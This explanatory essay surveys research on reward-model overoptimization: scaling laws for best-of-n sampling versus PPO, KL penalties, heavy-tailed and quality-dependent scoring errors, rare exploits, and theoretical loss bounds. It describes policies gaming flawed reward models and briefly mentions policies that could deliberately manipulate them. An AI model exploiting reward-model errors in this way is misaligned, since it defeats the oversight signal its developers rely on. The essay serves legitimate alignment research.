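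$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how much errors in the proxy then lower it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

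Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They also extrapolated their formula for reinforcement learning from small divergences to larger ones, but they made only the best-of-n prediction before collecting the data to test it.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. A developer could therefore use small reward models to estimate how far it is safe to optimize a larger one.

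The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

One of the charts in the paper labels the peak score $\alpha/2\beta$, but that expression is the distance at which the peak occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

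Suppose best-of-n has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and reinforcement learning has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$. These values are invented, but they give curves like those Gao and colleagues describe.

| KL divergence (nats) | Answers best-of-n needs | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
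| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 0.80, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at 0.90 at about 20 nats, then declines slowly to 0.85 at 36 nats. In general, the gold score returns to the base policy's level at four times the KL divergence of its peak under best-of-n, and at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times under reinforcement learning.

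The predicted peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the coefficients. If $\beta$ were 0.18 instead of 0.20, the peak would move from 20 to 35 nats, while the peak for best-of-n would move only from 4.0 to 4.9. A small error in fitting the curve could therefore lead a developer to train much too long.

### What the comparison found

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the base policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

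The methods look much more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning still starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needs a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n. But it later peaks at a higher gold score. Best-of-n therefore seems better for light optimization, and reinforcement learning can achieve more if the developer stops training at the right time.

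Stopping at the right time requires some measure of the true reward, and a KL penalty did not remove that need. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not improve its gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the base policy, though the researchers do not know why.

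The study also varied the size of the policy. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

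Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons made them harder to overoptimize. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many new comparisons helped a lot.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. Suppose they divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

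$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Under this formula, the peak gold score with $k$ stages is $k$ times as high as with one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short. It is still consistent with the Atari experiments, where fresh feedback corrected exploits that a frozen reward model would have kept rewarding.

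### Does the extra KL divergence matter?

If two policies have the same proxy score, it is unclear whether the one further from the base policy is worse. Researchers debated this in the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022), an AI Alignment Forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A commenter called davidad argued that selection is safer than training. In ordinary text, features that impress people, such as careful-looking reasoning, tend to occur with features that people want, such as consistency with known facts. Training for impressive answers can break this correlation, while selecting among the base policy's answers preserves it. Buck replied that the ideal solution under a KL penalty also preserves it. Both that solution and best-of-n reweight answers by score alone, so answers with equal scores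 keep their relative frequencies.

The disagreement then depends on whether actual training comes close to the ideal solution. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, gave an example in which it does not. Suppose the score and the true reward of an answer each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Best-of-1,000 then raises the average score to 3.24 and the average true reward to 1.62. Training could reach the same average score in many other ways.

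| How the policy reaches an average score of 3.24 | KL divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 1.62 |
| KL-optimal policy | 5.3 | 1.62 |
| Training that raises only the score | 7.0 | 0 |
| Training that raises score and true reward equally | 7.0 | 3.24 |

Both kinds of training produce a higher KL divergence than best-of-n, but one gains no true reward and the other gains twice as much as best-of-n. A high KL divergence can therefore show that the policy has departed from the ideal solution, but not whether the change was good or bad.

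In the forum discussion, Buck cited Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The commenter LawrenceC pointed out that reinforcement learning still had a much higher KL divergence at equal proxy scores. davidad first thought that a KL penalty would remove this difference, but withdrew the claim after LawrenceC pointed to the runs with a penalty. The extra divergence is therefore real, but in these experiments it did not come with a much lower gold score, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher peak.

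LawrenceC also described a case where best-of-n is clearly safer even if training finds the ideal solution. A million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence has a score of 100,000. Choosing at random among the sentences that score above 99 returns the bad one about once in 10,000 times. Keeping the bad sentence below half of all answers with a KL penalty requires $\tau$ above about 7,200. At that value, the best ordinary sentence becomes only 1.4 percent more likely relative to the worst, so the policy barely improves. The argument depends on an extreme error in the score, which developers could prevent by capping scores.

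Gao and colleagues themselves warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. Changes that don't affect quality can increase a policy's divergence from the base policy. If the base policy begins half of its answers with "Sure" and training makes it do so every time, the divergence is 0.69 nats, though the answers are no better or worse. A serious change can produce a smaller divergence. If the frequency of a harmful answer rises from one in 1,000 to one in 10, and all other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is only 0.37 nats.

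KL divergence may still matter for abilities that the reward model does not score. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) found that a model's divergence from its base policy on a new task determined how much it forgot of its earlier abilities, and that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Best-of-n causes no such forgetting at any divergence, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

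### When a perfect ranking teaches badly

The experiments with gold models concern reward models that make mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning can also do badly with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly. Best-of-n is always optimal with such a reward model, because it uses only the ranking.

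Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. Training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar{r}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average score. If all the answers that the policy is likely to give have almost the same score, every one of these changes is close to zero. Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores across the policy's answers the reward variance.

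The three answers from the discussion of the reward-result gap illustrate this. They are shown here with their original scores, which rank B above A, and with a set of flat scores that rank all three correctly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Original score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Flat score | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, the true reward rises about 30 times as fast with the original scores as with the flat ones. If training continued long enough without a KL penalty, the original scores would lead to B, worth 0.6, and the flat scores would lead to A, worth 0.9. A developer with a limited training budget might stop long before the policy trained on the flat scores had caught up. Best-of-n benefits from the flat scores without any further training. Best-of-4 earns 0.75 with the flat scores and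 0.63 with the original ones, and best-of-64 earns 0.90 and 0.60.

This is a clear case of the reward-result gap. The best answer has the highest flat score, so reward-model error, which is defined by the choice of the top-scoring answer, is zero. The policy falls short only because training has not yet made it give that answer.

Part of the shortfall can also come from the training objective. With a KL penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, even perfect optimization of the flat scores would raise the probability of A only from 0.20 to 0.23, because the differences between the scores are small relative to the penalty. In that case, the developer would have to weaken the penalty or spread out the scores, because more training would not help.

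Razin and colleagues prove that for language models the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks almost all pairs wrongly but scores a good answer much higher than the rest. This second result assumes the simple policy with one logit per answer and exactly calculated updates.

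Their experiments tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary training. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of rated answers, using a simpler relative of PPO. A reward model called ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its judgments, varying the share of training comparisons that came from the policy's own answers. Another reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but had scores that were closer together. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

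| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

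The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. Across the five learned reward models and the squeezed one, the improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment deliberately included the squeezed model, which is perfectly accurate, so it does not show that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

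The reward model's accuracy mattered more with longer training. The true reward leveled off sooner with the learned reward models, and it could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors. With more accurate reward models, the policy also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence.

In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, those gains did not lead to the highest true reward.

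Multiplying all scores by a constant does not seem to help. It increases their variance, but in practice training estimates each update from a sample of answers, and multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise in those estimates. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results.

A real reward model never ranks every pair correctly, and its average accuracy doesn't fully predict how well it works with best-of-n either. It could rank 99 percent of pairs correctly and still give a bad answer the highest score, and best-of-n would select that answer if $n$ were large enough.

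### Comparisons with newer models

Studies from 2026 use newer and larger models but do not repeat the whole comparison between best-of-n and PPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest to the original experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It uses information theory to derive a scaling law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. The law explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the paper's measurements.

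Aouad and colleagues found that the law held for both best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the base policy's answers according to their scores. In theory, policy tilting is also the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This suggests that the different curve Gao and colleagues found for PPO may come from how PPO changes the policy, rather than from a basic difference between selecting answers and reweighting them. Testing that explanation would require running PPO in the same experiment.

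*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write their verdicts as text, often after some reasoning, instead of returning only a number. It uses their judgments to train policies through online direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of the policy's own answers. The paper takes it as well established that there is a gap between a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons and the quality of the policy it trains, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' results.

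### Limits of a synthetic gold reward

A gold model makes these experiments practical, but it is also a learned reward model and has errors. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues report the answers that best-of-n selected using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| $n$ | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
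| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer to this riddle is a sponge. The proxy scored a tornado higher, and the gold model correctly scored it lower. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so the change from $n = 10$ to $n = 30{,}000$ counted as an improvement. The curves average over many questions, which reduces the noise in single results but does not remove errors that the gold model makes consistently.

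Even if a gold model predicted human judgments perfectly, experiments that use it would not measure the errors in those judgments. In the forum discussion, davidad distinguished a person's quick approval of an answer from the verdict of a research group with unlimited time to examine it. Gold-model experiments measure how well a proxy reproduces something like the quick approval, but his main concern was how far that approval differs from the research group's verdict. Gao and colleagues name the failure to measure this difference as the main limitation of their work.

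These experiments also used judgments without the disagreements and mistakes of human annotators, because the gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in the *WebGPT* environment, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one set of prompts. They warn that the scaling laws may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

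The proxies and the gold model may also share errors, because they had the same type of architecture and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices. If both overrate the same kind of answer, optimizing against the proxy also raises the gold score, and the increase looks like a real gain. The higher peak for reinforcement learning is probably the finding most vulnerable to this problem, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n does, toward answers that the people who trained the gold model may rarely have compared.

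## Why selecting on an imperfect score lets errors through

An answer can get the highest score among $n$ candidates because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Choosing by score therefore tends to raise the average error along with the average quality. As $n$ grows, the true reward may keep rising, level off or fall, depending on how the errors are distributed.

### Independent noise

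In the simplest case, the score $r$ is the true reward $u$ plus an unrelated random error $e$. If both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean 0, the expected true reward of an answer with score $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; r$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the true reward and the error. If both variances are 1, half of any high score is real. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores have variance 2, so the best of 100 scores averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} = 3.55$, and the answer behind it is worth 1.77.

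| $n$ | Score of the selected answer | Its true reward | True reward with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

This is regression to the mean. AI researchers call it the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The score overstates the gain from selection, but the true reward never falls as $n$ grows. If the error variance were 3 instead of 1, only a quarter of the score would reflect true reward, and the best of 100 answers would have a score of 5.02 and a true reward of 1.25. The gain would be smaller, but increasing $n$ would still help.

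### Errors at the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what has to go wrong before more samples do harm. Let $g(t)$ be the average true reward of the base policy's answers at percentile $t$ of the score. Since the percentile of the answer that best-of-n returns has density $n t^{n-1}$, its average true reward is

$$\int_0^1 g(t)\, n\, t^{n-1}\, dt$$

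If $g$ never decreases, this average never decreases with $n$. So increasing $n$ can make best-of-n worse only if a higher score goes with a lower true reward somewhere along the ranking. Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve of true reward against $n$ can't have more turning points than $g$.

As $n$ grows, the weight $n t^{n-1}$ concentrates near the top of the ranking. At $n = 64$, 47 percent of the returned answers come from the top 1 percent of the base policy's answers. Suppose a reward model ranks the lower 99 percent perfectly, with $g(t) = t$, but the answers in the top 1 percent are worthless.

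| $n$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

This reward model errs only when exactly one answer in a pair comes from the top 1 percent, so it ranks 98 percent of pairs correctly. Yet best-of-256 sampling is much worse than a single draw.

Testing at a smaller $n$ may not reveal the problem. If only the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking is faulty, the fault changes the average true reward by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the range of possible rewards. For $\delta$ of one in 100,000, this bound is 1 percent of the range at $n = 1{,}000$ and 63 percent at $n = 100{,}000$.

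An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when a pattern that holds among ordinary answers fails among extreme ones. Reward models are prone to it because they learn mostly from comparisons of typical answers.

*Whether or Where?* includes an experiment that shows how an unfamiliar input can produce such a failure. Four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets. When the models were given both question and answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount as $n$ grew. When they were given only the answer, one model failed on the harder set, MATH-500. Accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ instead of 64 and was 6 percentage points below the peak by $n = 256$. The failure disappeared when the researchers kept the usual question-and-answer format but masked the question, so missing information alone doesn't explain it. The unusual format probably mattered.

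### Heavy-tailed errors

Even errors that have nothing to do with the answer's quality can cancel the gains from selection if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, whose probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(e > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

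When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is probably almost all error. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and the base policy produces both equally often. The table shows the chance that an answer is good, given its score, for three error distributions. The normal distribution has light tails, Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, and the Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, is on the border between them.

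| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's $t$ errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

To score 20, a good answer needs an error of 19 and a bad one needs an error of 20. With normal errors, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as an error of 20, so the answer is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, the smaller error is always 2.7 times as likely, and with Student's $t$ errors it is only 1.2 times as likely. With Student's $t$ errors, about one answer in 90 scores above 5 and one in 7,000 scores above 20. Raising $n$ therefore makes best-of-n select higher-scoring answers, and the chance that the selected answer is good falls back toward the 50 percent for a single random answer.

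Gui and colleagues prove the same three outcomes for any bounded true reward with independent errors. As $n$ grows, the true reward of the selected sample approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the base policy's average with heavy-tailed errors. In simulations up to $n = 512$, true reward always declined with Student's $t$ errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. A stronger correlation between score and true reward delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward did not decline in that range, although in theory it should eventually decline there too.

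Kwa and colleagues prove similar results when the true reward has no upper limit. They model selection as keeping only answers that score above a threshold. If errors are independent and light-tailed enough, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward has much lighter tails, the average returns to that of the base policy.

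Heavy tails also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose a base answer scores above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x \geq 1$. About one answer in a billion then scores above 1,000, and these answers average 1,500. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time gains 15 points of average score with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, it again gains 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The KL divergence can shrink toward zero while the average score stays high, without any improvement in the true reward. Best-of-64 can make the one-in-a-billion answers at most 64 times as common, so they add only about 0.0001 points to its average score.

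### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

To find out, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't guarantee them, and samples of this size can't show what happens one time in a million.

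They therefore also used a method for attacking language models to search for high-scoring inputs. The best input it found scored only about two points above the Llama model's average. The Llama model would write this input with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$, so best-of-n would need around $10^{582}$ samples to find it. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would be 13 nats from the base policy and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. Stronger attacks might find worse inputs.

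Gao and colleagues found that the true reward falls under strong optimization, which independent light-tailed errors can't cause. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. The features that make a reward model overrate an answer, such as excessive length, may also make the answer worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested.

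### Errors that depend on quality

When scoring errors depend on answer quality, even normally distributed errors can make selection harmful. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The best of $m$ normally distributed scores lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above their mean. The difference between the two groups' mean scores therefore largely decides the contest when $n$ is small, but the group with the larger standard deviation wins when $n$ is large.

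If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy therefore rises at first and later falls toward zero. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher than incorrect ones on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000, and if it is 1.3, $n^\star$ is about 260. The reward model ranks about 73 percent of correct–incorrect pairs correctly in both cases, so a pairwise test would hardly distinguish them. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores how common correct answers are.

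Selection can let errors through even when the score is unbiased at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The score has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 for answers worth between −1 and 1, and no error for all other answers. With a perfect reward model, the average true reward of the selected answers would grow without limit as selection got stronger. With this score, almost all the highest-scoring answers are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so the true reward stops growing. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre answers worth close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

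Selection can also produce answers worse than the base policy's average. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal with mean 0 and their variance depends on the true reward, best-of-n converges to the level of true reward where the errors vary most. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, best-of-n eventually returns them. In one simulation of this failure, the reward model still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

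### A rare exploit

The examples so far spread errors over many answers. A reward model may instead have one serious fault that only a rare answer exploits. Suppose this answer always gets the highest score and has a base probability of $p = 1/10{,}000$. Best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the $n$ draws. As with a rare good answer, the probability of that is $1 - (1-p)^n$, or 0.64 percent for $n = 64$. To compare this with a limit on KL divergence, consider a policy that returns the exploit with probability $q$ and leaves the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged. Its divergence from the base policy is

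$$q \ln \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Best-of-64 has a divergence of about 3.17 nats. At $q = 0.42$, the first term is $0.42 \times \ln 4{,}200 = 3.50$ and the second is $0.58 \times \ln 0.58 = -0.32$, for a total of about 3.2 nats. A policy with the same divergence as best-of-64 could therefore return the exploit about 42 percent of the time.

| Method | Chance of returning the exploit |
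|---|---|
| One draw from the base policy | 0.01% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.04% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.64% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 99.8% |
| Any policy within 3.17 nats of the base policy | Up to 42% |

The 42 percent is the most the KL limit permits, and training may produce less. To reach it, the policy must use all of its allowed divergence to make the exploit more likely. If all other answers had equal scores, the KL-optimal policy would do this only if the exploit scored about $8.9\tau$ higher, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. A smaller gap would make the exploit rarer. Training also has to sample the exploit before it can reinforce it, and at first the exploit appears only about once in 10,000 answers.

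Best-of-64 isn't safe either if a single bad answer can cause serious harm. If 1,000 users send prompts with a fault like this one, about six of them will receive the exploit.

A planner with no base policy has neither limit, so how rarely a person or a trained policy would choose the exploit doesn't matter. The planner carries out the exploit whenever its search finds it. A planner that follows the gradient of the predicted reward doesn't have to find the exploit by chance.

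### Coverage and the unavoidable loss

Developers rarely know the shape of a reward model's errors, but they may be able to estimate the average size. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do with only that knowledge. They measure the reward model by its squared error on the base policy's answers to a prompt:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(r(y) - u(y))^2\right]$$

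They compare the method with a good target policy $\pi^*$, and count as its loss the amount by which its average true reward falls short of the target's. How hard the target is to match depends on coverage, which they measure with the coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A larger coefficient means worse coverage. If the target always gives one particular answer and the base policy gives it one time in 100, then $C = 100$.

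Huang and colleagues prove that for every method there is a case in which it loses at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \varepsilon^2}$$

The proof applies to coefficients of 16 or more. The square root arises because a small average error is compatible with a large error on a rare answer. If an answer has base probability $1/C$ and the reward model is wrong about it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, that error adds only $\varepsilon^2$ to the average squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 100$, the reward model could be wrong by 0.1 about the answer that the target gives. Nobody can tell from the scores whether this answer is better or worse than it looks, so any way of choosing will be wrong in some cases. For these values, the lower bound is 0.025.

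Best-of-n can do much worse when $n$ is large, because its worst-case loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. An answer with base probability $1/n$ appears among the $n$ draws about 63 percent of the time, and the reward model may overrate it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it may be overrated by 0.1 at $n = 100$ and by 1.0 at $n = 10{,}000$, which is the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

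A small $n$, however, may miss the good answers. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best $n$, the worst-case loss is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. They give another algorithm that reduces it to about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. For $C\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$, those losses are about 0.10 and 0.03.

Best-of-n needs no such replacement when the maximum of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is close to its average $C$. With a well-chosen $n$, it then comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. The maximum and average are close when answers are simply right or wrong. For example, if the base policy is right 5 percent of the time and the target gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, the ratio is 20 for every correct answer, so its average and maximum are equal. For open-ended answers, the maximum can be much larger than the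 average. Suppose the target gives one answer with probability 1/1,000, the base policy gives it with probability one in a million, and the policies otherwise agree. The maximum is then 1,000, but $C$ is only about 2.

### Measuring win rate instead

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by changing how they measure both performance and reward-model error. They replace the average true reward with the win rate, the chance that an answer is truly better than a random answer from the base policy, with ties counting half. They replace the squared error with the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is essentially the share of pairs of base-policy answers that the reward model ranks wrongly.

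They argue that both measures fit practice better than squared error does. Developers train most reward models on comparisons and seldom observe a numerical true reward. Doubling all the scores also changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects.

With these measures, the loss of best-of-n has two parts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\max\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - n,\; 0\right)\right]$$

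The first part arises because best-of-n can make wrongly ranked answers up to $n$ times as common. The second part is the share of the target's probability that exceeds $n$ times the base policy's. Best-of-n can't reproduce this share because it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the base policy.

Sriraman and Block prove that for any method there are cases where the loss is about as large as this sum at the best value of $n$, so best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For example, if the target always gives an answer with base probability 1/50 and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} = 0.001$, the best $n$ is about 50 and the loss is about 5 percentage points of win rate. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking because the first term of the sum keeps growing with $n$. In this example it reaches 1 at $n = 1{,}000$, where the bound no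 longer guarantees anything.

### Where the two papers disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Both papers find that a very large $n$ can lead to reward hacking and that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. Their results differ when rewards take many values, because Huang and colleagues rely on rare answers with unusually high rewards, which strongly affect the average reward but hardly change the win rate.

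Suppose 999 in 1,000 base answers are worth between 0.50 and 0.51, and the other is worth 1.00. A method that always returned the best ordinary answer would have an average value of 0.51 and a win rate of 99.9 percent against base answers. Always returning the exceptional answer instead would almost double the average value but raise the win rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

The disagreement is about which measure developers should care about. Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true reward means much when people only compare answers. Their argument is strong for a chatbot that people judge by preference, but weaker where rare mistakes do great harm, because win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as one that is slightly worse than the alternative. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average reward, so their favorable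 result doesn't rule out such mistakes.

The two groups also interpret the same experiments differently. Huang and colleagues report that their algorithm, with its main setting tuned, had a higher average accuracy than best-of-8,192, though the difference was often within the margin of error. Sriraman and Block consider best-of-n with a tuned $n$ the better comparison, and say it mostly did better than Huang and colleagues' algorithm.

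### Evidence from mathematics and code

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers measure the true reward. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a reward model that predicts whether a solution is correct, and used it to choose among a language model's solutions to grade-school word problems. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. In most of their tests they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with less computation.

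Newer reward models vary widely in how well they work at large $n$. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-8,192 with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
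|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
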